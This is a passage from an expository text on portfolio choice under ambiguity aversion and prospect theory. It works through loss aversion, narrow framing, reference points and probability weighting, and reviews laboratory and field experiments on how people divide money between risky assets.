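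| Relative ambiguity aversion | Probability of the 9% return |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 0.01 | 73% |
| 0.04 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 24% |
| 0.3 | 17% |
| 2.2 | 9% |

At the highest level of ambiguity aversion, the fund manager acts as if the stock returned 3.5% a year on average instead of 7.8%. When the fund's value is in the middle of the range, going from low to high ambiguity aversion roughly halves the share of the fund she puts into stock. Borgonovo and colleagues conclude that ambiguity aversion restrains the risk-taking that bonuses encourage.

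Ambiguity aversion only partly restrains the manager. Her payment is the same for any fund value below 1, so her best plan leaves the fund with nothing in sufficiently bad markets. In the model, more ambiguity aversion makes her accept this outcome in a wider range of markets, even as she holds less stock. The example also can't show her leaving the market, since even the bad return of 3% is higher than the safe one. These figures come from a model with chosen parameters, so they show what such a manager would do, not how real managers behave.

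### Why learning may not remove ambiguity

If ambiguity comes from a lack of information, it might fade as investors watch the market. In the maxmin model with m = 5% and σ = 20%, reducing k from 6% to 4% takes an investor from holding no stock to holding 25% of her wealth in stock, and reducing it to 2% takes her to 75%. Bad or confusing news could raise k enough to make her sell it all. Epstein and Schneider report that learning that reduces ambiguity can produce a substantial trend towards owning stocks, because a smaller k has the same effect as a higher premium. Under expected utility, learning mainly reduces variance, which affects holdings less.

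But some information is ambiguous. Epstein and Schneider imagine a series of urns, each containing one ball of the same colour, with a single coin toss deciding whether that colour is black or white. Each urn also holds two or six other balls, half black and half white, and that number changes from urn to urn without explanation. A bettor sees a ball drawn from the first urn and then bets on the next urn.

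Before any draw, the chance of black is between 45.2% and 54.8%. Drawing a black ball is stronger evidence that the coin toss came up black if the urn held two other balls than if it held six. Because she doesn't know which it was, the chance of black in the next urn is now between 46.9% and 58.7%, a wider range than before. Many draws could eventually convince her that the coin toss came up black, but the chance of black in the next urn would still be between 57.1% and 66.7%, because she can't learn how many other balls it holds.

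A maxmin investor also reacts unevenly to such evidence. She judges each bet by its worst case, so she treats the black ball as weak evidence when she considers a bet on black and as strong evidence when she considers a bet on white. She therefore gives bad news more weight than good news. An investor may do the same with a company's results if she can't tell how reliable they are.

Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, reach a more optimistic result under different assumptions. They start with probabilities over the possible distributions, as in the smooth model, and use them to build a set of priors that is larger for more ambiguity-averse investors. The investor judges each portfolio by the worst prior in the set. As data concentrate her beliefs on a single distribution, the set shrinks to that distribution, leaving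 only risk.

Which result applies to stocks depends on whether returns come from a fixed distribution that investors can learn from the data. If the economy keeps changing in ways they don't understand, some ambiguity could remain indefinitely. Even if the average US premium never changes, ninety years of returns leave a sampling error of 3.5 points, and halving it would take another 270 years of data.

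## What prospect theory implies for a portfolio

An investor who follows prospect theory may also hold no stock. But not all of the theory's departures from expected utility reduce her holdings. Loss aversion discourages her from buying stocks, while the curvature of the value function can make her want to borrow without limit to buy them. Probability weighting makes long shots more attractive to her.

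### When a loss-averse investor buys

Start with loss aversion alone. The investor's reference point is what her money would have earned in the safe asset, so she counts a gain when a stock beats that return and a loss when it falls short. A dollar of gain counts once and a dollar of loss counts λ times. If she puts $X into the stock, its value to her is

X·(G − λL).

Here G is the average gain, counting losses as zero, and L is the average loss, counting gains as zero. She buys only if G/L is greater than λ.

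Suppose the stock beats the safe return by 30% or falls short of it by 20%, with equal chances. Then G is 15%, L is 10%, and the ratio is 1.5. The average excess return is 5%, and an expected-utility investor with logarithmic utility would put 83% of her wealth into this stock. With λ = 2.25, each dollar of stock is worth 15 − 2.25·10 = −7.5 cents to the loss-averse investor, so she buys none. Selling short is worse, at about −24 cents per dollar.

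Buying less doesn't help, because the penalty for losses is first-order, like the penalty for ambiguity in the maxmin model.

Whether she buys depends on λ. She stays out if λ is 1.955, the average in the larger meta-analysis of loss aversion, but buys if it is 1.3, the figure from the smaller one. Bernard and Ghossoub (2009), in *Static Portfolio Choice under Cumulative Prospect Theory*, point out that fund analysts already use a ratio of this kind, called the Omega measure, to rate investments.

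### How often she looks at her returns

In 1963 Paul Samuelson described offering a colleague a 50:50 bet to win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would take 100 such bets.

Samuelson proved that refusing one bet but accepting 100 was inconsistent with expected utility, provided the colleague would refuse the single bet at any wealth he might reach along the way. After 99 plays he would rather skip the last one, so he should prefer 99 plays to 100. By the same reasoning he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

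Benartzi and Thaler show that loss aversion can explain both answers. If losses count 2.5 times, one bet scores

½·200 − ½·2.5·100 = −25.

Two bets have a one-quarter chance of winning $400 in total, a one-half chance of winning $100 and a one-quarter chance of losing $200. Judged together, they score

¼·400 + ½·100 − ¼·2.5·200 = +25.

If the colleague judges the same two bets one at a time, they score −50 in total. So he should accept two or more bets as long as he doesn't watch each one. With 100 bets, he would win $5,000 on average and have less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing money.

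Stock returns accumulate in a similar way. The stock fund from the earlier examples has an average excess return of 5% a year and a standard deviation of 20%. If returns are normally distributed and simply add up over time, the gain–loss ratio rises with the evaluation period, which is the length of time over which the investor adds up returns before feeling them as a gain or loss.

| Evaluation period | Chance of a loss | Gain–loss ratio |
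|---|---|---|
| One month | 47% | 1.20 |
| Three months | 45% | 1.37 |
| One year | 40% | 1.87 |
| Two years | 36% | 2.43 |
| Five years | 29% | 4.10 |

An investor with a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 2.25 buys only if she judges her returns about every 20 months or less often, so she would not buy if she judged them every year. Even someone with λ = 1.3 would not buy if she judged her returns every month.

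Benartzi and Thaler call the combination of loss aversion and a short evaluation period "myopic loss aversion". The evaluation period can be much shorter than the time someone plans to invest. Their example is a young person saving for retirement in 30 years who feels the gains and losses every quarter, when a letter arrives from her mutual fund. In their model, someone who reviews her retirement savings once a year invests much like someone saving for a holiday a year away.

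Myopic loss aversion could explain why most investors struggle to believe that their horizon shouldn't affect their share of stocks, since stocks are more attractive to a loss-averse person who can wait before judging the result. It also suggests a simple remedy, checking returns less often. Benartzi and Thaler estimate that an evaluation period of about a year would account for the historical equity premium.

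### Judging stocks by themselves

So far the investor has considered only the stock. But most people also own a house or depend on a job, and this changes the calculation a great deal.

Suppose her house will gain or lose $20,000 this year, with equal chances, whatever happens to stocks. She is considering putting $10,000 into the stock that gains 30% or loses 20%, and λ is 2.25. Considered alone, the stock scores ½·3,000 − ½·2.25·2,000 = −750. Now suppose she combines the stock with the house before deciding what counts as a gain. The house alone scores −12,500. With the stock, her four possible results are +$23,000, +$18,000, −$17,000 and −$22,000, which score −11,687.50. The stock raises her score by 812.50, so she buys it.

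Loss aversion has little effect here because the stock doesn't determine whether she ends up ahead. If the house has risen, she is ahead either way and gives both of the stock's outcomes a weight of 1. If it has fallen, she is behind either way and gives both a weight of 2.25. She would buy $66,667 of the stock, the amount at which its gain would exactly cover the loss on the house.

To stay out, she must therefore judge the stock at least partly by itself, which economists call narrow framing. Barberis, Huang and Thaler (2006) argue in *Individual Preferences, Monetary Gambles, and Stock Market Participation* that it may matter more than economists had realised. They found that a wide range of utility functions have trouble explaining why people refuse small, favourable, independent bets without narrow framing in the model.

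In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices that show narrow framing. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of the 150 people, 73% chose both the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, those options give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better in either case. When later experimenters pointed out the combined results, people stopped choosing the worse pair.

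People probably frame some risks more narrowly than others, and rarely ignore the rest of their wealth completely. Barberis and Huang (2009), in *Preferences with frames*, allow for this by adding two terms together. One is an ordinary utility of total wealth, and the other is the loss-averse value of the stock's own gains and losses, multiplied by a weight b. If an extra dollar of total wealth adds a to her utility, she accepts a small 50:50 bet only if

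gain/loss > (a + bλ)/(a + b).

With b = 0 the right-hand side is 1, so she accepts any favourable bet. As b grows, the right-hand side approaches λ, and she behaves as if the bet were all she had.

Barberis and Huang applied the model to an investor with half her wealth in a house or another risky asset that she can't sell. She divides the rest between a safe asset and a stock market whose average return and risk are similar to those of the asset she can't sell. The correlation between the market and that asset is only 0.1, so stocks would diversify her wealth well. The table shows the percentage of the remaining half that she puts into stocks, where A is her ordinary risk aversion.

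| Weight b | A = 1.5, λ = 2 | A = 1.5, λ = 3 | A = 5, λ = 2 | A = 5, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 86% | 44% |
| 0.02 | 100% | 70% | 82% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A narrow framer will buy a company's shares if she expects a high enough return from them, but she will turn down other stocks that an expected-utility investor would buy for diversification. She could therefore end up with just a few stocks.

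An earlier survey, Barberis and Huang's *The Loss Aversion / Narrow Framing Approach to the Equity Premium Puzzle* (2006), uses a similar model to calculate the premium investors would demand. With A = 1.5, λ = 2 and b = 0.1, the premium is 4.63 percentage points. The same investor, with $75,000, would pay $6,269 to avoid a coin toss that left her with either $50,000 or $100,000, while an expected-utility investor with A = 30 would pay $23,791. Narrow framing can therefore produce a large premium without assuming that people are extremely averse to every large risk. Barberis and Huang also found that longer evaluation periods reduce the premium but don't eliminate it, and they consider narrow framing more important to the result than the yearly review.

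People might frame stocks narrowly for two reasons. One is regret, because buying stocks is a specific decision that they can later blame themselves for. The other, from Kahneman, is that people decide intuitively, using whatever information comes to mind most easily. News reports tell investors how the market did last year, but not how their house, job and shares did together. Someone who feels regret has a lasting reason to avoid stocks, whereas investors who rely on intuition could learn to do better, and the equity premium would then shrink.

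### Nothing, or as much as she can borrow

If the value function is linear and a stock passes the test, each dollar of it has positive value and two dollars have twice as much, so an investor should keep buying without limit. The curvature that Kahneman and Tversky gave the value function doesn't solve this problem, because although it makes each further gain worth less, it also makes each further loss hurt less.

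In the 1992 estimates, gains and losses have the same exponent, 0.88. Doubling a position therefore multiplies the value of its gains and the pain of its losses by the same number, 2^0.88 = 1.84, so it can't change which is larger. If one dollar of stock has a negative prospect-theory value, the investor's best position is zero. If the value is positive, she should borrow without limit, and if it is exactly zero, she doesn't care how much she holds.

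With the 1992 exponents and probability weights, the stock that gains 30% or loses 20% has a critical λ of about 1.32. Someone with λ = 1.35 would hold none of it, and someone with λ = 1.30 would want an infinite amount. Nobody invests like this. Lenders would limit the second investor's borrowing, but in the model she would then borrow as much as they allowed.

Mathematicians call a problem like this ill-posed, meaning the investor can always raise her score by taking a larger position. Jin and Zhou (2007), in *Behavioral Portfolio Selection in Continuous Time*, warn that this happens easily in prospect-theory models if the value function and the probability weights don't fit together. For a single period, He and Zhou (2011), in *Portfolio choice under cumulative prospect theory*, show that the most important factor is how strongly people dislike a very large loss compared with an equally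 large gain, which they call the large-loss aversion degree. With equal exponents for gains and losses, it equals λ.

Bernard and Ghossoub work out what happens when the exponents differ. Let α be the exponent for gains and β the exponent for losses. If β is larger, the pain of losses eventually grows faster than the value of gains, and the best holding is finite:

X = (αG/(βL))^(1/(β − α)).

G and L are now the weighted values of the gains and losses on a one-dollar position, with λ included in L.

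This solution has its own problems. With α = 0.80 and β = 0.88, the power outside the brackets is 12.5, so reducing λ by 10% multiplies the holding by 3.7, and reducing λ from 2.25 to 1.3 multiplies it by about 950. Economists don't know anyone's λ precisely enough to predict a portfolio from this formula. The formula also leaves out the investor's wealth, so a student and a millionaire with the same preferences would hold the same number of dollars in stock. Bernard and Ghossoub reply that people with very different wealth may well have different exponents.

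The unequal exponents also mean that the investor always buys at least a little stock. For a small enough position, the gains now outweigh the losses whatever λ is, so she is no longer loss averse about very small amounts. Bernard and Ghossoub accept this, citing experiments in which people sometimes violate loss aversion. But this version of the theory can't explain why so many families own no stock.

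Other fixes include a value function that levels off for large losses and gains, and a rule that final wealth can't be negative. Some risk limits may also help. *The Interplay between Utility and Risk in Portfolio Selection* (2025) proves that a one-period problem has a finite solution in every market only if the utility function or the risk measure is sensitive to large losses. Value at risk and expected shortfall, which banks commonly use, don't guarantee this. The most natural repair seems to be adding an ordinary utility of total wealth, as Barberis and Huang do in their model of narrow framing, because people presumably care how rich they end up.

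### Paying for a small chance of a large gain

Probability weighting makes rare prizes more attractive, but loss aversion makes a lottery ticket less attractive because the buyer will probably lose her stake. The table shows which effect is stronger for three tickets that are each worth $1 on average. The last column gives the most that someone with the 1992 parameters would pay for each ticket if she judged it by itself.

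| Chance of winning | Prize | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $0.73 |
| 1% | $100 | $1.56 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $3.26 |

She would pay too much for the two long shots and too little for the 10% chance. The last price is the least certain, because the 1992 curve is unreliable for such rare events.

Barberis and Huang showed in *Stocks as Lotteries* (2007; journal version 2008) that even an investor who looks at her whole portfolio might overpay for one small lottery-like stock. They first considered a market in which all returns are normally distributed and investors have the same preferences. In that market, the relative prices of stocks follow the same rule as under expected utility. Since value scales with position size, investors hold a finite amount of stock only if the premium makes them exactly indifferent to how much they hold. With the 1992 estimates and a market standard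 deviation of 15%, that premium is 7.5%.

A model market includes a very small supply of a security that pays $10 with a probability of 9% and otherwise nothing. Its payoff is unrelated to the rest of the market. With a safe return of 2%, risk-averse expected-utility investors would price it at 0.9/1.02, or about $0.88. When the investors follow prospect theory instead, it costs $0.925, and buyers earn on average 4.7 percentage points a year less than on the safe asset.

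At that price, an investor is equally happy holding none of the new security or holding 8.6 cents of it for every dollar in the rest of the stock market. A smaller purchase makes her worse off, because she accepts a poor return without much changing her chance of becoming rich. At 8.6 cents, the extra chance of a large gain makes up for the poor return and the added risk. Beyond that, a bigger jackpot adds too little value to justify buying more. So some investors buy a sizeable stake and the others buy none, even though they all have the same preferences.

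This can also lead to badly diversified portfolios. When Barberis and Huang added more securities of the same kind, up to ten, investors still preferred a large stake in just one. Spreading the money would have reduced the chance of a very large gain faster than it reduced the risk.

Other investors could profit by selling the overpriced security short, but they would risk a rare, very large loss. In the model, allowing short sales of a single such security changes its excess return only from −4.7% to −4.6%. With hundreds of such securities, the overpricing would shrink considerably because short sellers could spread their risk.

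The result also depends on fairly precise numbers. The overpricing disappears if the chance of the jackpot is above 10.5%, if λ is above 2.48, or if the parameter of the weighting curve rises from 0.65 to more than 0.68 (a higher number means less distortion). Tversky and Kahneman's own estimate of this parameter is below 0.68 for gains and just above it for losses, so their data don't clearly settle whether the effect should exist at these odds.

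Barberis and Huang suggest that a taste for long shots could explain the low average returns on newly listed companies, private businesses and firms close to bankruptcy. In *Household Portfolio Underdiversification and Probability Weighting*, Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2023) later linked people's measured probability weighting to how they diversify.

### What counts as a loss?

All these results depend on the reference point, and Kahneman and Tversky never gave a general rule for choosing it. Many portfolio models use the safe return instead of current wealth, partly because it makes the mathematics easier. This choice is also plausible, since someone whose stocks earned 1% when her savings account would have paid 4% may well feel she has lost.

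The choice of reference point can determine whether the investor owns stocks at all. Suppose the safe asset pays 4%, and the stock again does 30 points better or 20 points worse. Value is linear and λ = 2.25. If her reference point is the safe return, she holds no stock. If it is a return of zero, she can put up to 20% of her money into the stock without risking a loss, because the bad outcome would at most use up her 4% interest. Within that range she cares only about the average return, so she buys. Beyond 20% the bad outcome becomes a loss, so she stops there.

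A more ambitious investor, with a target of 7%, also buys the stock. The safe asset is sure to leave her three points short, so she puts 10% of her money into the stock, just enough to reach her target if the stock does well. In this example, an investor avoids the stock completely only if her reference point equals the safe return. Fortin and Hlouskova (2022), in *Prospect theory and asset allocation*, likewise find that loss aversion and the reference return affect less ambitious and more ambitious investors differently.

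Small changes in the reference point may matter less when an investor chooses among many risky assets. In the portfolios computed in *Decision Making under Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2022), moving the reference point from zero to the safe rate barely changed the weights, because the safe rate was close to zero. Raising it to the average return produced portfolios with a lower average return and higher volatility.

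The reference point may also lag behind an investor's wealth. Benartzi and Thaler mention evidence from Thaler and Eric Johnson that people who have just won money are less loss averse about bets that don't risk all of their winnings, perhaps because they still measure from where they started. Similarly, an investor who judges a share by the price she paid may take risks to get back to that price. This may help explain the disposition effect, the tendency to sell winners more readily than losers.

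Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed a more general answer in 2006 and 2007. In their theory, the reference point is what a person recently expected. If she expected a gamble, she compares each result with every result she thought possible. Her total utility is the ordinary value of the money plus the value of the gains and losses from these comparisons.

An investor is again deciding whether to put $10,000 in the stock that gains $3,000 or loses $2,000 relative to the safe asset, with λ = 2.25 and equal weight on the two parts of the score. If she expected to stay in the safe asset, buying the stock scores 500 for its average gain and −750 for the gains and losses she would feel, so the total is −250 and she doesn't buy.

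Now suppose she expected to own the stock. If she sells, she gives up an expected $3,000 half the time and avoids an expected $2,000 loss the other half, which scores

½·2,000 − ½·2.25·3,000 = −2,375.

If she keeps it, the result matches her expectation half the time. A quarter of the time it is $5,000 better, and a quarter of the time $5,000 worse. Including the average gain of $500, keeping the stock scores

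500 + ¼·5,000 − ¼·2.25·5,000 = −1,062.50.

A person who planned to own a stock does better to keep it, but the same person would refuse it if she hadn't planned to own it. An employer that puts new workers' pensions into stocks by default might therefore change what they want.

Kőszegi and Rabin's proposal makes the reference point less arbitrary, but economists can't easily observe what people expected. In another version of the theory, the choice itself sets the expectations. Masatlioglu and Raymond (2016), in *A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence*, prove that if gains and losses are linear and people don't choose dominated options, this version describes exactly the choices that fit two older theories at once. Neither of those theories has a reference point, so choices alone couldn't show that people were comparing results with their expectations.

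### Two reasons to own no stock

Loss aversion and maxmin ambiguity aversion both put a kink in an investor's preferences at the point where she holds no stock, but learning the true odds could persuade only the ambiguity-averse investor to buy.

A loss-averse investor who looks at returns less often becomes more willing to buy, because gains accumulate faster than losses. Looking less often doesn't make a maxmin investor more willing to buy, because her worst case is a bad average return. If she fears a premium of −1% a year, she fears about −5% over five years.

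With an average excess return of 5% a year, cutting the standard deviation from 20% to 10% raises the yearly gain–loss ratio from 1.87 to 3.5. This brings an investor with λ = 2.25 into the market, but not a maxmin investor whose worst-case premium is negative.

To stay out of stocks, the loss-averse investor also has to frame them narrowly, judging them apart from her other risks. If she considers them together, the risk of owning a house can be enough to make her buy stocks. The maxmin investor can consider all her wealth together and still stay out, provided her doubts about stocks are separate from her doubts about everything else.

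Many people may be slightly averse to both losses and ambiguity. Suppose an investor has λ = 1.5 and reviews her returns once a year. If she is sure of the 5% premium, the ratio is 1.87, which exceeds her λ, so she buys. She would also buy if she weren't loss averse but thought the premium could be as low as 2%. But if she is loss averse and plans for 2%, the ratio falls to about 1.29, and she stays out.

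## Experiments in which people divide money between assets

In an experiment, researchers can control what investors know about the odds and when they see their returns. Researchers have mostly tested the two challenges to expected utility separately, using assets with unknown odds to study ambiguity aversion and varying how often people see their returns to study loss aversion.

### Ellsberg's urn as a portfolio

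In *Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment* (2014), Ahn, Choi and colleagues gave 154 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, an investment version of Ellsberg's three-colour problem. In each round, a subject divided a budget between three accounts by buying tokens in them. The computer would draw one account, and she would receive only the tokens she held there. She knew that one account had a one-third chance of being drawn, and that the other two shared the remaining two thirds in unknown proportions. Token prices differed between accounts, so she had to weigh buying many cheap tokens against spreading her money.

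Each subject made 50 such choices, with new random prices each time and no feedback on earlier rounds. At the end, the computer randomly picked one round and paid subjects 50 cents per token for it. An account could hold at most 100 tokens, so the largest possible prize was $50. Since subjects didn't know future prices, they could hardly use the random choice of round as a hedge.

A subject who dislikes ambiguity can avoid it by putting equal amounts in the two unknown accounts. With 40 tokens in the known account and 30 in each of the others, she has a one-third chance of 40 and a two-thirds chance of 30, whatever the unknown odds are. Ordinary caution could also lead her to hold equal amounts in two accounts, but it would have the same effect if one of them were the known account. Ahn and colleagues therefore compared the pairs, leaving out portfolios that were completely safe or all in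 one account. Subjects put nearly equal amounts in the two unknown accounts 32.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% and 28.2% for the two pairs that included the known account. This suggests some ambiguity aversion, but the difference isn't large.

To measure each person's attitude, Ahn and colleagues used a kinked model. The subject gives a fraction a of the unknown two thirds to whichever unknown account would pay her less. If a is ½ she follows expected utility, and if a is 1 she follows maxmin. When one unknown account is cheaper than the other, moving money into it buys her extra tokens but exposes her to the unknown odds. An ambiguity-averse subject keeps equal amounts as long as the higher price divided by the lower one is no more than a/(1 − a). The estimates therefore translate into price differences that a subject would pass up:

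| Subject's position in the sample | a | Largest price difference she ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.506 | 2% |
| 75th percentile | 0.562 | 28% |
| 90th percentile | 0.632 | 72% |
| 95th percentile | 0.706 | 140% |

The median subject behaves almost like an expected-utility investor, but a few people would give up a lot to avoid ambiguity. Ahn and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that a was exactly ½ for 65.6% of subjects. Another 24.7% were significantly ambiguity averse, and 9.7% were significantly ambiguity seeking. No subject had an estimated a of 1, so the pure maxmin model fitted no one.

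Some subjects also tended to hold equal amounts of a known and an unknown account, which ambiguity aversion doesn't explain. To account for this, Ahn and colleagues added a third parameter to their model to measure pessimism, the tendency to give too much weight to the lowest payoff, whichever account it is in. This resembles the rank-based weights in cumulative prospect theory. With pessimism in the model, they could not reject subjective expected utility for 64.3% of subjects. The share who were significantly ambiguity averse fell to 10.4%, fewer than the 24.7% who misweighted payoffs by rank, meaning they were significantly pessimistic or optimistic.

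A test can fail to reject a theory for someone who doesn't follow it, because fifty somewhat erratic choices can leave a wide margin of error around the estimate of a. This is one reason for the contrast with Halevy, who treated every difference between a subject's prices as deliberate and counted only about 20% of subjects as ambiguity neutral.

### How far people are from each theory

The estimates also depend on an assumed formula for utility, and even a person who chooses almost at random gets an estimate. Dembo and colleagues studied the same 154 subjects using a method that assumes no formula and measures how much a person's budgets would have to shrink before her choices fit a given theory.

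Suppose a subject has $20 to spend on each of two occasions. The first time she buys portfolio X, although Y would have cost only $18. The second time she buys Y, although X would have cost $19. Her first choice implies that she prefers X to Y, and her second implies the opposite. If both budgets were cut by slightly more than 5%, she could no longer have afforded X on the second occasion and the contradiction would disappear, so her score is 0.95. Roughly speaking, her inconsistency wasted up to 5% of her money.

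A similar score measures how well her choices fit stricter theories. Her choices score high for expected utility only if they fit some fixed utility function averaged over the three accounts with equal probabilities. Equal probabilities are natural because nothing distinguishes the two unknown accounts, and Dembo and colleagues found that other fixed probabilities fitted no better.

Some sets of choices are consistent but fit no single set of probabilities. Suppose tokens cost $1.00 in unknown account X, $1.20 in the known account and $1.40 in unknown account Y. A subject buys 25 tokens in X, 35 in the known account and 10 in Y. Buying more of the known account, which has a one-third chance, than of the cheaper X implies that X has less than a one-third chance. When the prices of X and Y are swapped, she swaps her holdings of the two, which implies that Y also has less than a one-third chance.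 But the two chances must add up to two thirds, so they cannot both be less than one third. Her portfolios show the same pattern as the choices in Ellsberg's paradox.

Dembo and colleagues calculated scores for several theories. One is the kinked model that Ahn and colleagues used, but with any utility function allowed. Another is probabilistic sophistication, in which a person has one set of probabilities and never picks a portfolio that is plainly worse under them, but may combine probabilities and payoffs in any other way. Cumulative prospect theory is a special case of this if the person weights the three accounts alike. The loosest theory covers the whole multiple-priors class and requires only that the person treats the two unknown accounts alike and never picks a portfolio that is plainly worse given the odds she knows. The table shows the share of subjects whose score is above each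 level.

| Theory | Above 0.85 | Above 0.90 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 53.9% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| Kinked model | 70.8% | 39.6% | 15.6% |
| Probabilistic sophistication | 66.2% | 44.8% | 22.1% |
| Better of those two for each subject | 74.0% | 50.0% | 23.4% |
| Whole multiple-priors class | 83.1% | 68.2% | 38.3% |

The multiple-priors class was bound to do at least as well as the others, since it includes all of them as special cases. To test whether its advantage came only from this flexibility, Dembo and colleagues simulated subjects who chose at random but were as close to probabilistic sophistication as the real ones. The multiple-priors class improved the scores of real subjects more than those of simulated ones, so at least some of the improvement comes from a systematic response to the unknown odds. A more direct check would be to apply the multiple-priors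 class to people who know all the odds, because any improvement there could not come from ambiguity.

The kinked model fitted 42.9% of subjects better, probabilistic sophistication fitted 44.8% better, and the two tied for the rest. This is close to a direct test of Ellsberg's kind of departure from expected utility against Kahneman and Tversky's, and neither did clearly better. Using the better-fitting model for each subject would reduce the apparent waste by more than 2.5% of the budget for just over half of the subjects, and by more than 5% for 28.6% of them.

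Two subjects chose so differently that an average of them would describe neither. One put nearly equal amounts into the two unknown accounts almost every time, and scored 0.66 for expected utility, 0.85 for the kinked model and 0.93 for the whole class. The other spent the same amount of money on each account, as someone with logarithmic utility would, and scored 0.99 for expected utility.

### Did Ellsberg refute expected utility for investing?

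To judge how much the unknown odds lowered the scores, Dembo and colleagues used an experiment of their own with 168 other subjects. It was the same except that everyone knew each account had a one-third chance. The scores for closeness to expected utility were statistically indistinguishable in the two experiments, as were the scores for basic consistency.

This is compatible with the finding that multiple priors fit so many more people, because subjects can be equally far from expected utility for different reasons. When they knew the odds, most of the distance came from contradictory or plainly worse choices, which hardly any theory allows. The further gap between probabilistic sophistication and expected utility was only about a fifth as large. When they didn't know the odds, multiple priors could account for more than half of the distance for 80 of the 154 subjects.

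The two analyses of the Berkeley data are also compatible. Ahn and colleagues tested whether each person's choices leaned measurably towards or away from ambiguity, while Dembo and colleagues measured the total distance between the choices and the theory, including mistakes. Someone who chooses erratically can be far from the theory without leaning either way on ambiguity.

This experiment therefore supports Ellsberg's argument for some investors. A few people invested in a way that no single set of probabilities could explain, and many more had a mild tendency to do so. But the results count against the broader claim that ambiguity is the main reason expected utility fails in portfolio choice. Most people's aversion to ambiguity was too weak to make them ignore even modest price differences, and errors accounted for about as much of their behaviour as ambiguity did.

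### Markets with ambiguous securities

The Berkeley subjects could buy as much as they liked at the computer's prices. In a market, somebody has to own every security, so when one trader avoids a security, it affects the others. Bossaerts, Ghirardato and colleagues (2010), in *Ambiguity in Asset Markets*, studied this with people who traded securities among themselves. The payoffs depended on a draw from an urn like Ellsberg's, where the odds were known for one colour but not for the other two.

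In this theory, a sufficiently ambiguity-averse trader refuses to hold an ambiguous portfolio over a range of prices, so she holds the two ambiguous securities only in equal amounts. Suppose the market contains four more units per person of one ambiguous security than of the other. If half the traders insist on equal amounts, the other half must each hold eight extra units. The more plentiful security then has to be cheaper than if everyone shared the imbalance. A very risk-averse trader affects prices differently, because she still takes on a small part of the imbalance.

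Some traders refused ambiguous positions, and they are the closest laboratory counterpart to the maxmin investor who stays out of stocks. Ahn and colleagues summarise the results as showing that differences in ambiguity attitudes had important effects on both holdings and prices. One weakness is that holdings also depend on traders' beliefs about the odds and each other, which the experimenters could not observe.

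Füllbrunn, Rau and Weitzel (2014), in *Does ambiguity aversion survive in experimental asset markets?*, report that most earlier studies found little or no sign of ambiguity aversion in markets. They compared two ways of trading. In a call market, the organiser collects orders and carries them all out at one price, so traders learn little from each other while trading. In a double auction, traders post and accept offers continuously. Ambiguity affected the call markets when the asset provoked strong aversion, but it had no effect in the double auctions. Most stock trading today resembles a double auction, which suggests that individual investors' aversion to ambiguity could often have no effect on prices, even if it still affects who owns which assets.

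But two other experiments did find lower prices. In *The effect of ambiguity on price formation and trading behavior*, ambiguity lowered prices, reduced trading, and widened the gap between buying and selling offers. *On Booms That Never Bust* used a type of market in which laboratory traders are known to bid prices far above an asset's value. Prices tended to be lower when that value was ambiguous than when it was merely risky. Bubbles formed in both cases, but they did not crash when the value was ambiguous, so traders in that experiment did not react to ambiguity just by staying away.

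### Seeing results less often

In 1997, Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters published what became the standard test of myopic loss aversion. In each of nine rounds, Dutch students received 200 cents and decided how much to bet. A bet had a one-third chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a two-thirds chance of losing the stake, for an average gain of about 17% of the stake. One group chose a new bet every round and saw each result. The other group chose a single bet for three rounds at a time and learned the results only after all three.

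The students who saw every result bet 50.5% of their money on average, and the others bet 67.4%. Expected utility does not obviously explain a difference this large, since both groups faced the same odds. Myopic loss aversion does, because someone who bets in each of three rounds has only a 30% chance of ending up behind, compared with 67% for a single round.

The theory predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. If gains and losses count in proportion to their amounts, the gain–loss ratio is 1.25 for one round and 1.56 for three. Only people whose loss aversion λ is between those two numbers should respond to the schedule, and they should go from betting nothing to betting everything. Someone with λ = 1.955, the average in the larger meta-analysis, shouldn't bet under either schedule, but the typical student bet about half under the one-round schedule.

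Richard Thaler, Tversky, Kahneman and Alan Schwartz published a related experiment in the same year. Their subjects divided money between two funds over 200 simulated periods and had to learn from experience how the funds behaved. The subjects who saw results most often took the least risk and earned the least. In another version, the experimenters raised all the returns so that nobody could lose money, and people took more risk even when they saw results often. This is stronger evidence that the possibility of losses in particular had discouraged them from taking risk.

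Results from students may not apply to investors. In 2005, Michael Haigh and John List repeated Gneezy and Potters's experiment with 54 traders from the Chicago Board of Trade and 64 students. The students bet about 51% of their money with frequent feedback and 62% with infrequent feedback, while the traders bet about 45% and 75%. Experience seemed to have strengthened the effect, although people who choose to become traders may differ from students in other ways.

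The effect can also influence market prices. When Gneezy, Arie Kapteyn and Potters let subjects trade a risky asset in 2003, it sold for more if traders received information less often and had fewer chances to change their holdings. They noted that Israel's largest mutual fund manager, run by Bank Hapoalim, had switched from monthly to quarterly reports so that occasional falls in price would not scare investors.

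### A field experiment with professional traders

Larson, List and Metcalfe (2016), in *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, studied currency traders who, unlike traders in a laboratory, did not know they were in an academic study. They invited the traders to test a new trading platform. Each trader managed an imaginary £1 million for two weeks and could move money in and out of one risky fund at any time. For every £500 of profit, the trader earned £1 of credit on a related platform. The average reward was £1,010 ($1,454), about 37% of two weeks' pay at the traders' average salary.

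The fund followed the dollar's value against the euro, magnified 300 times. Its designers made a rise in the dollar move the fund slightly more than an equal fall, so that the fund would tend to gain. They did not tell the traders this formula. One group, chosen at random, could see the fund's price change every second, and the other saw a new price only every four hours. Both groups could trade whenever they liked, so they differed only in how often they saw prices.

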